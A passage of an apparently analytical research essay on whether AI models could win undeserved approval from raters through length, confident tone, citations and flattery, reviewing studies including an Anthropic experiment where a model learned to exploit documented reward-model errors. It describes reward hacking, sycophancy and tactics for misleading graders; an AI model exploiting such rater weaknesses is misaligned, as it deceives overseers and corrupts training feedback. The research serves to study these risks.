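Experiments support this pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave undergraduates strong or weak arguments for a policy they opposed, and varied how expert the source was. The quality of the arguments mattered most to students the policy would affect, and the expertise of the source mattered most to the others. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, found a similar pattern in advertising,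 where a product's endorser had more influence on people with less reason to care about the product. The number of arguments can work the same way. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe an experiment in which people who seemed to be judging by rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

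Most people fall somewhere between the two extremes, and cues gain influence as careful thought declines. A simplified formula shows what this could mean for a rating:

score = w × quality + (1 − w) × cues

Here *w* is the weight a rater gives to the content of an answer. Suppose a plain, correct answer gets 8 for content and 4 for cues, and a polished but flawed one gets 5 and 9. The plain answer wins only if *w* is above 0.625. A rater who weights content and cues equally would prefer the flawed answer, by 7 points to 6.

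Petty and Cacioppo's most useful prediction for rating is that even a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to evaluate a message "may be forced to rely on simple cues". That ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, distraction and how easy the message is to understand. A conscientious generalist with five minutes to judge an answer about chemotherapy fits this description well, and may have little to go on except how the answer reads.

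Safeguards such as better pay, warnings and spot checks mostly raise raters' motivation, so they should help when a rater could find a mistake but isn't trying, as with the broken links that Anthropic's raters rewarded. They should do little for a rater who wouldn't recognise the mistake. Relevant expertise and worked solutions raise ability, so they should help even a rater who is already trying hard.

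The effect of a rubric is harder to predict. A criterion such as "each step follows from the previous one" directs raters' attention to the content, while "cites reputable sources" could lead them to give marks for a cue.

Another principle of the theory suggests that raters are more vulnerable. Opinions based on cues tend to fade sooner and are easier to reverse than opinions based on arguments. This is a problem for an advertiser, who needs customers to stay convinced until they reach the shop, but not for a model in feedback training, because the developer records the rating within minutes and the rater's later doubts don't change the data.

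A weakness of the theory is that the same feature can play several roles. A citation can be good evidence, a cue that saves the reader from thinking, or a reason to read more carefully. The theory can therefore explain almost any result after the fact. Its predictions are clearest when researchers vary readers' motivation or ability and measure how a cue's influence changes. Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, note that others have revised and extended the theory over three decades.

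The finding about dense claims shows why the ambiguity matters. People may have been persuaded by twenty claims because they weighed each one, or because twenty seemed like a lot. A rater who weighs each claim might reject an answer over a single bad one, while a rater who is impressed by the quantity will be more persuaded by extra claims even when some of them are false.

### Six tactics to test

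Six tactics are worth testing on raters. Experiments on the public give good evidence for some and mixed evidence for others. The last column gives the conditions under which each should also work on raters if Petty and Cacioppo are broadly right.

| Tactic | Evidence from the public | When it should work on raters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense claims | More claims went with larger shifts in Hackenburg and colleagues, but fact-heavy instructions weakened GPT-5 | There are too many claims to check in the time allowed |
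| Confident tone | Hedging went with smaller shifts in Chen and colleagues | The rater can't tell how much certainty the facts justify |
| Polish, meaning fluent wording and tidy formatting | No direct test in these experiments, though attractive presentation is a typical cue | The rater can judge the writing more easily than the content |
| Cited authority | Expert sources persuade people who are not weighing the arguments, but named sources had no clear link with persuasion in Chen and colleagues | The rater doesn't open the source or can't follow it |
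| Flattery | Affirming people's concerns went with larger shifts, though this is milder than flattery | The rater wrote the question or shares the opinion being praised |
| Emotional appeal | Moral appeals went with larger shifts in Chen and colleagues, but moral reframing did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues | The rater identifies with the user, or warmth is one of the criteria |

A confident tone can also backfire. The instructions for InstructGPT's raters favoured caution, so a model that had learned only that the public dislikes hedging would have started out hedging too little for them.

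### What a model can read about graders

People who grade, and people who hope for good grades, have also written a great deal, much of it on the public web, so pretraining may also teach a model how graders are persuaded.

Some of this material concerns the raters of language models. OpenAI published parts of the instructions it gave to InstructGPT's raters, and journalists have quoted Google's guidelines for Gemini. Research papers on annotator bias describe particular mistakes and report how common they are. Online workers use forums to compare tasks and trade advice about getting through them. Even Yudkowsky's and Cotra's warnings about raters' errors are on the web for a model to learn from.

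Much more text deals with other graders who work under similar conditions. Examiners mark many essays against a written scheme. Peer reviewers are experts who fill in a form by a deadline, often for papers slightly outside their speciality. Guides to grant writing advise applicants to echo the wording of the funder's criteria and to put the main point on the first page, because a tired reviewer may skim the rest. Lawyers learn to write for judges, who are hard to charm and who hear about the weaknesses in an argument from opposing counsel. None of these readers is a typical member of the public, and a rater with a rubric and a time limit has more in common with them than with someone watching an advertisement.

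Pretraining could teach a model about graders even where nobody has described their habits. Suppose a web page shows a student's essay followed by the mark and the examiner's comments. To predict the mark, a model has to learn which features of an essay go with high marks. If examiners tend to favour long essays, the model can learn this from enough examples without reading that examiners have such a bias. Published peer reviews can teach a model about reviewers in the same way when they appear with the paper and its scores. These examples are similar in form to the data that developers use to train reward models.

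Much of what a model would learn this way is harmless or useful. Advice to students mostly explains how to do better work, and an answer that defines its terms because examiners like definitions may well be a better answer. This knowledge earns a model undeserved approval only when the model can produce the features graders look for without the quality they normally indicate.

It is less certain how much today's models have absorbed from such text and whether they can apply it to raters. Training data drawn from much of the web plausibly includes text about annotator bias, as it does for most subjects with a research literature. But developers filter their training data and rarely publish it, so outsiders usually can't confirm that a particular model was trained on a particular set of guidelines. A model might also be able to describe a bias when asked but never use that knowledge when writing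 an answer.

*Inferring the Overseer* (Henry, 2024) proposes a test for this second ability. Henry works at Atla, a company that builds AI graders, and published the plan without results. The model would receive correct information, false information, or no information about which AI system is judging it. If it scores higher with correct information than with false, it must be adapting to that particular judge.

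The same test could work with people. Researchers might tell a model, truthfully or not, that its rater is a pharmacist with five minutes to spare. They would also have to check the accuracy of the answers, since a model told that its reader is a pharmacist might score higher by writing a better explanation for pharmacists.

### A model that read about its grader

The most direct evidence that written knowledge of a grader can change a model's behaviour comes from a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models liked. They wanted a model with a known fault so that other researchers could practise finding it, but the way they created the fault is relevant to premise 1.

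The researchers began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it was unsuitable, and to numbers with a decimal place, such as "August has 31.0 days". Another AI system wrote more than 520,000 documents set in a world where a team at Oxford had discovered these errors. The documents included company memos, abstracts of scientific papers and a food blogger's post about chocolate. The researchers continued the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on these documents. In a multiple-choice quiz about their contents, the average probability it gave the correct answers rose from 42% to 90%.

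Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They first had it imitate example answers that did so, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each error it exploited. They held back the other five errors by removing example conversations in which any of them could have applied and leaving all five out of the reward. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems followed by a few extra rhyming lines about writing the poem. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it could.

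| Stage | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The figures don't start at zero because some ordinary answers happen to match, as when a cake recipe contains chocolate.

The rise from 17% to 45% on the held-out errors is the important result. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a summary of the work for general readers, points out that the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had read that reward models favour them. A control run that skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training supports this explanation, since exploitation of the held-out errors reached only 20%.

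The filter had missed some examples of the held-out errors, so the model might have learned from those instead. The researchers therefore ran the training again without the imitation stage, and the model still began to exploit errors its training data had only described.

Another experiment tested errors that were in none of the documents. The model saw several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered quirk of reward models, such as favoring the word "riveting", and then answered a question about a different article. After training, it was more likely to adopt the quirk than when a similar article described the tastes of mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no such distinction, so this ordinary model, at least, showed little special tendency to follow reward models' preferences when it learned of them.

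The experiment therefore shows that a model can use written facts about its grader in situations where training never rewarded it for doing so. This matters for the skeptical reply, because a model that knows such facts would not have to discover each of the grader's weaknesses by trial and error. But these facts were unusually easy to learn, because hundreds of thousands of documents stated them outright and agreed with one another. Real research on raters is scattered, and its findings often conflict.

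The knowledge was also about reward models, not people. In the documents' fictional account, researchers had even ruled out human raters' preferences as the cause of the reward models' errors. The model also never fooled a real grader. The reward in the final stage was simulated, and Marks and colleagues report that real reward models penalise answers of this kind.

It is less clear whether reading was enough to change behaviour without any rewards. In the main run, the documents alone made almost no difference. But the researchers had placed a marker before each document, partly to stop the model from reproducing such text in conversation. When they left the marker out, reading alone did make the model exploit the errors more often. To get the full effect, they also had to use examples in the imitation stage from a version of the model explicitly instructed to maximise its reward-model score.

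The experiment cannot show whether ordinary pretraining gives a model usable knowledge of its raters. The control run without the documents doesn't test this, because the errors were invented and the original model could not have read about them. A fair test would use errors documented in real raters and a model that knows about raters only from the web. Researchers would reward the model for exploiting some of these errors, then check whether it began to exploit the others.

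## Do length, confidence, formatting and citations sway trained raters?

A long or confident answer may also be a good one, so a rater who prefers it isn't necessarily wrong. To show that a surface feature wins undeserved approval, researchers have to vary the feature while keeping the answer's quality constant, or measure each answer's quality independently. Testing premise 3 also requires comparing ordinary and trained judges, ideally on the same answers. Most available studies meet only some of these conditions.

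### A confident tone hides mistakes from crowdworkers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model either to write as if it knew the subject very well or to write cautiously, as if it didn't. Other instructions called for complex or simple language. Workers on Prolific, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, then marked each answer for factual errors and other faults. Because changing the tone might also change the number of errors, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of fault themselves.

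The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers' own check had found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

A model could exploit this systematic error. Complex language didn't have the same effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed, so they gave the model less credit for those answers than it deserved.

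A separate group scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). This is weak evidence by itself, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, since factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did, and factual errors are harder to spot.

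Hosking and colleagues used their own annotations as the standard, so they couldn't test whether tone sways careful experts too. They also had advantages that few raters have, such as being able to take as long as they liked and having a good idea of what to look for. But the result does apply to crowdworkers of the kind who rated Anthropic's early models. Hedging also went with smaller shifts of opinion among the public, so a confident tone seems to help with both groups.

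### What fifty extra words are worth

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) directly compares lay and expert judges. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected the results by hand. Some versions were about 100 words long and others about 50. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

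The lay judges were 377 American workers on Mechanical Turk with long records of accepted work. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They weren't specialists, and the researchers had chosen questions that needed no special knowledge.

Judges compared answers in pairs, and each version received an Elo rating, as chess players do. Ratings start at 1,000 and rise with each win. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that version A should win against version B:

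expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

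By these ratings, crowdworkers would choose the long answer with several major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, while experts would choose the short correct one 69% of the time. Education therefore made a difference when the errors were major. But experts rated the long answer with about three minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers, almost the same as the short correct one, which was fifty words shorter.

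Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost the same for accuracy as short correct answers (955 against 963). Experts were better at spotting the errors, but they also rated long correct answers well above short correct ones for accuracy (1180 against 1040), although neither contained any mistakes. On helpfulness, experts preferred the longer correct answer by 229 points, and crowdworkers by only 62. That isn't necessarily a bias, because 100 words often help a reader more than 50. By a simple count of choices, though, the experts were the judges least biased towards length.

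Much of the crowdworkers' trouble telling the versions apart was probably inattention, which adds only random error. A group that clicked at random would rate every version close to 1,000, and most of the crowdworkers' ratings were close to 1,000. The near tie between 955 and 963 therefore doesn't show that the falsehoods fooled people. The crowdworkers' preference for longer versions was more consistent. In all six pairs of versions that differed only in length, both groups gave the longer one a higher overall rating.

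The figures for experts are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, spending about two minutes on each. The errors were also crude by today's standards, and a current model optimized to mislead raters would be unlikely to produce one as obvious as Floga.

### Lawyers and longer documents

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, on work from their own field. Eleven worked at large American law firms and took part unpaid. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data, which typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The 30 tasks resembled work for corporate clients, such as rewriting an indemnification clause or finding the weaknesses in an opponent's motion.

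The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents at three levels of quality by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six points, including depth, precision and completeness. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the results and thought the differences were realistic.

For some tasks, a lawyer scored one document of each level against a rubric that legal experts had written. For others, the lawyer compared the three documents in pairs and chose the better one each time, with no ties allowed.

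| | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row. For the second row, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels, then compared it with the intended ranking on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). On this scale, the rubric rankings were almost unrelated to the intended ones.

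The lawyers' choices look far better when pooled because random errors cancel out. The lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is independent and has a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time.

But in this experiment, a shared bias towards length would also have looked like good judgement, because the higher-quality document was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Someone who always picked the longer document would have been more accurate than every lawyer in the study.

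The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by as many words as it had been shorter. For instance, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. These lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change, and they chose it 43.7% of the time afterwards.

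To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues split it into two parts. *L* is the advantage of being the longer document, and *Q* is the advantage of everything else about the excellent one, both in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2*L* = 26.6, so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. *L* is therefore about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 44% to 94%.

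The calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that *Q* stays the same after the rewriting. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to fill 1,400 words instead of 600 may add padding or useful analysis. If it added enough useful analysis to make the weaker document as good as the excellent one in every respect but length, *Q* would be zero after the rewriting. Length's contribution would then be only the lawyers' 6.3-point shortfall from 50%, or 31% of the original advantage. If the extra words were mostly padding that made the document worse, length's true share would be higher than 66%.

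These figures are consistent with length having no effect only if the rewritten documents became better than the excellent ones. That is possible, since the same model wrote both and "intermediate" is a vague instruction. Lawyers also have good reasons to value length. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and completeness was one of the six points on which the researchers had asked for better work. So part of the 13.3 points may be deserved, but the strong version of premise 3 holds only if all of it is, which seems unlikely.

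The size of the length gap didn't seem to matter much. Lawyers preferred the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much. If so, a model would get most of the benefit by writing slightly more than the alternative.

Lawyers chose the higher-quality and usually longer document 71% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 65% of the time in the faster half, so haste doesn't explain the preference well.

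Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-quality document about 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more chose it only 56% of the time. The more experienced lawyers may have been worse judges, or they may have been less impressed by extra pages. By the calculation above, a lawyer who ignored length and saw only *Q* would choose the excellent document 57% of the time. The data can't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't report the reversed comparisons by experience and only seven lawyers had 20 years or more in practice.

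*JudgmentBench* tells us less about formatting. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, including length, sentence length, reading difficulty, and the number of headings and list items. Their predictions scored 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They didn't separate the contribution of headings and lists from that of length. Every document also followed the same detailed layout rules, so the lawyers never chose between a tidy document and a messy one.

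### Did the rubrics protect the lawyers?

Premise 2 relies partly on rubrics, and the 54.2% in the table can be read as evidence for them. Lawyers using a rubric gave the longer document the higher score only about 54% of the time (counting ties as half). The better document was nearly always the longer one, so length and quality together added only about 4 points above chance. In the follow-up experiment, where lawyers chose between pairs, length alone added about 13 points. A model trained on these rubric scores would therefore have had much less to gain from writing at length.

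It would also have gained little from doing better work. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The better document scored higher in about 13% of all comparisons and lower in about 11%. Ties could arise if, for example, a criterion gives one point for mentioning a deadline, because a document that mentions it in passing gets the same point as one that explains what follows from missing it.

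These rubrics were on the right subject, since 80% of the 84 criteria the researchers examined matched one of the six points they had varied, mostly completeness. Removing the deductions for errors also hardly changed the lawyers' results. The criteria may have been too coarse for documents that all came from a very capable model, and finer ones might have worked better.

Deductions had a larger effect when GPT-5.4 graded the same documents. It gave better documents more points for meeting criteria but also deducted more points from them, and the two nearly cancelled out. It gave the higher-quality document the higher score only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A longer document gives a grader more places to find fault, so a rubric that deducts points for each fault can reward a model for writing less.

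A rater's general impression can also distort the scores for individual criteria in a rubric. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Being off topic should have lowered their scores for relevance but not for factual accuracy, yet the crowdworkers marked them down for both. Similarly, an answer that makes a good overall impression could score higher for accuracy without being more accurate. This may be why the experts in Wu and Aji's experiment rated longer correct answers as more accurate than shorter ones.

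A rubric is a good defence against surface features only if its criteria also distinguish better answers from worse ones. A rubric that gives nearly every answer the same score is hard to exploit but useless for training.

### Researchers don't simply reward more citations

Citations can make an answer look trustworthy, and Anthropic's early raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) looked for similar habits among scientists. They analysed two existing sets of judgements on AI answers to scientific questions, SciArena, which has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has 169 by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level training. The judges could open the sources in both.

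The researchers measured the number of citations and also their diversity, which is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites the same paper four times scores 0. The table shows how the chance of winning changed with a typical increase (one standard deviation) in each feature, with the others held constant.

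| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points | No significant effect |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to, because when two answers have equally diverse sources, the one with more citations is often repeating the same papers, which adds clutter but no evidence. So a model couldn't win these judges over simply by adding more citations. They also penalised in-text citations missing from the reference list and listed references never cited in the text, since such mismatches are a visible sign of carelessness or invention.

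However, nobody varied the citations on purpose, so something else about the answers may explain these patterns. Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the claims. A model that cited a range of real but irrelevant papers, each listed correctly, would have had all the features these judges preferred, and only a judge who read the papers would have noticed that they were irrelevant.

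The results for length seem to conflict with each other and with *JudgmentBench*, probably in part because the studies could control for different things. SciArena covers 23 models, so its analysis could adjust for each model's general quality and for content missing from the other answer. The small effect that remains suggests that its raters gave no extra credit for length itself. ResearchQA always compares the same two models, so if judges liked the wordier one for some other reason, that would look like a preference for length. The lawyers' preference also includes the effect of any useful content that came with the extra words, which the SciArena analysis partly removes.

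This is some of the best evidence for the skeptic's view, since trained judges assessing familiar material apparently didn't reward length for its own sake. But SciArena shows only a correlation, while Yang and colleagues deliberately changed the length, and the lawyers' choices changed with it.

AI graders behaved differently. Of the four models that Hou and colleagues tested on the same answers, two clearly favoured longer ones in SciArena and three did in ResearchQA. In ResearchQA, scrambling the words in an answer's reference titles made all four models less likely to choose it. But swapping the web addresses so that titles no longer led to the right papers reduced preference by only 2 to 4 points. The models couldn't follow links, so they could check only whether a reference looked right.

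### Raters often don't finish long answers

A long answer may win approval partly because raters don't read all of it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 Prolific workers looked at as they chose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. Workers had to move the mouse over the blurred text to read it. Three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

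Workers skipped few words at the start of an answer and more as they went on, especially in the answers they rejected, where they skipped about 40% more words than in the ones they chose. They most often reread the answer they ended up choosing. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people form a judgement partway through and use the remaining time to confirm it.

Skimming can be sensible, since a good ending won't save an answer that starts by misunderstanding the question. Workers who agreed with each other hadn't read more of the text than those who disagreed, so skimming didn't obviously make their judgements less reliable. But two people who both skip the last paragraph will both miss a mistake in it.

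The answers averaged under 150 words, so these workers were skimming texts much shorter than a legal memo or a typical answer from a current chatbot. If people also skim longer answers, a model would benefit from putting its strongest material first and its weakest claims last. Extra paragraphs could also make an answer look thorough to a rater who never reads them. The experiment didn't test either tactic. The workers were not professional raters, and they may have read less than usual because they had to uncover the text with a mouse.

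### Essay examiners and neuroscientists

Older research on examiners and scientists who judge writing professionally also provides evidence about the effects of training. It doesn't involve AI, but these judges were in much the same position as raters with a rubric or relevant expertise.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. Highly experienced examiners for TOEFL, a widely used test of English, had scored the essays from 0 to 5 with a rubric. Students' English proficiency and background factors such as gender and general ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding essay length raised this to 62%.

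Some of that increase may be deserved. The students had only 30 minutes, so a long essay could be a sign of fluency, and the measures of proficiency didn't include a separate writing test. The figure shows that length mattered a great deal to trained examiners, but it doesn't show how much of that influence was a mistake.

The researchers then gave 84 student teachers the same rubric and a selection of these essays, chosen so that length was unrelated to the examiners' scores. The student teachers scored the short essays higher, with an average of 3.11 compared with 2.70 for the long ones. They were hardest on essays that were both long and weak.

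Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more likely that the student teachers undervalued length than that the examiners overvalued it. But if the examiners gave long essays too much credit, a long essay they scored 3 would be worse than a short one with the same score, and the student teachers would have been right to mark it down. Without a standard independent of the examiners, we can't tell which group was biased.

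Training doesn't seem to automatically make people indifferent to length. The researchers mention two earlier studies where experienced examiners' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did. They also point out that professional examiners learn to see length as a sign of quality in this kind of essay, much as InstructGPT's raters learned to look for cautious wording.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychology findings more satisfying. Some of the explanations were good, and others merely restated the finding. Half also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing, such as that scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. These remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts. The experts found good explanations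 less satisfying with the remarks than without them.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a new version online in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Their 430 participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. The researchers estimated that it disappeared somewhere between the expertise of natural science graduates and that of people with a PhD in neuroscience or a related field.

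This is good evidence for the weaker version of premise 3, because a tactic that works on the public failed on experts. The tactic also worked on some well-educated people, so the protection seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from education in general.

Experts ignored decorative brain scans but didn't always notice when an explanation was missing. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small difference. More expert participants weren't significantly better at telling the two apart, and some experts gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the result.

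Length may be harder to resist because it is often informative. *JudgmentBench* and the TOEFL essays come from fields where thorough work tends to be longer, so professionals have reason to associate the two. A neuroscientist, however, can tell immediately that a remark about the frontal lobe adds nothing to the argument. This would explain why experts stop responding to features they know are uninformative but still respond to ones that have usually indicated good work. The public may share some of these habits. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, and explanations that named a phenomenon without explaining it.

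In the table below, "lay judges" includes crowdworkers, and "experts" includes anyone with training relevant to the task.

| Feature | Effect on lay judges | Effect on experts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Crowdworkers preferred longer answers | Lawyers' choices followed length when researchers reversed it, and examiners' scores rose with it, but researchers showed no clear preference in the larger dataset | Good that length can sway experts, weak on how much of the effect is undeserved |
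| Confident tone | Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers | Not tested, because the experts' own judgements were the standard | Good for crowdworkers, absent for experts |
| Formatting | Not tested separately | Headings and lists were among the features used to predict lawyers' choices | Very weak, because their effect was not separated from that of length |
| Citations | Anthropic's early raters often preferred answers with broken links | Researchers preferred more diverse sources but fewer citations, and penalised mismatched references | Moderate for experts but only correlational, anecdotal for lay judges |
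| Irrelevant technical detail | Raised ratings | No benefit for experts in the field, and sometimes a penalty | Strong, with a preregistered replication, but not tested on AI answers |

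## Does flattery work on a rater who is paid to judge?

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the cost of accuracy, is likely to work less well on raters who judge other people's conversations than on the public. If a chatbot calls somebody's poem brilliant, the poet may be delighted, but a rater who reads the exchange later has received no praise and has no poem to defend. The same goes for agreement with a user's opinions and sympathy for a user's troubles. A long answer, by contrast, can look thorough to anyone who reads it. Some raters judge conversations they took part in, though, and this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

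### Whose conversation is the rater judging?

People can judge answers to their own questions (first-person judging), as users do when they click a thumbs up, or answers to somebody else's (third-party judging). Paid raters can do either. InstructGPT's raters often had to guess what a customer had meant, while Anthropic's raters in 2022 wrote their own prompts.

In long conversations, it is hard to avoid having raters judge answers to their own messages. A rater writes a message, sees two answers and picks one, and the conversation usually continues from the chosen answer. A question inspired by Schulman suggests having different people write the messages and judge the answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this is impractical because the conversation has to continue in real time, so the person writing the next message can't wait for someone else's verdict.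 A second person could still judge the finished conversation, but too late to affect its course. A rater who picks the more agreeable answer at the first turn may therefore spend the rest of the conversation with a model that has already agreed with them.

Raters who write their own prompts are not quite users, because they are paid to ask and may not care about the answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's raters as playing the part of a user. Someone who asks for advice about an invented quarrel has less pride at stake than someone who has just had a real one.

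### Agreement in the early preference data

In 2023, researchers led by a team at Anthropic tested whether these raters' choices rewarded sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written, or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. For this they used the usual reward-model formula, but built the difference between the two answers' scores from the features:

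r_A − r_B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α measures how strongly raters favoured that feature when the other features were equal.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement alone would win at most about 56% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers.

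That effect is modest, and some of it was justified, since users are often right. The raters were also judging their own conversations, so the result can't show how outsiders respond.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested outside raters on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user stated the misconception, one answer argued for it persuasively, and another explained why it was wrong. Five screened crowdworkers, who could not check facts, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

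The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar trouble. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy. A bare correction said only something like "I don't think that's right," so a detailed answer could score higher by seeming more helpful.

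Flattery can't explain the crowdworkers' mistakes, because they didn't hold the misconceptions that the answers agreed with. They had read a convincing case for something false and had no way to check it. A rater who isn't being flattered may still approve a sycophantic answer, because an answer that supports a mistaken user's view often has to make the mistake sound reasonable.

Optimizing for reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the language model deferred to users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated more of users' mistakes, and its feedback on a user's work depended more on whether the user liked it. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or learning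 to imitate example answers had probably contributed.

### Do paid raters reward agreement less than users do?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared three sets of human judgements. An AI grader scored each answer on a seven-level scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

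| | Anthropic's 2022 data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Visitors to a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time with both Anthropic's crowdworkers and Arena's visitors, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement about as much as the public did.

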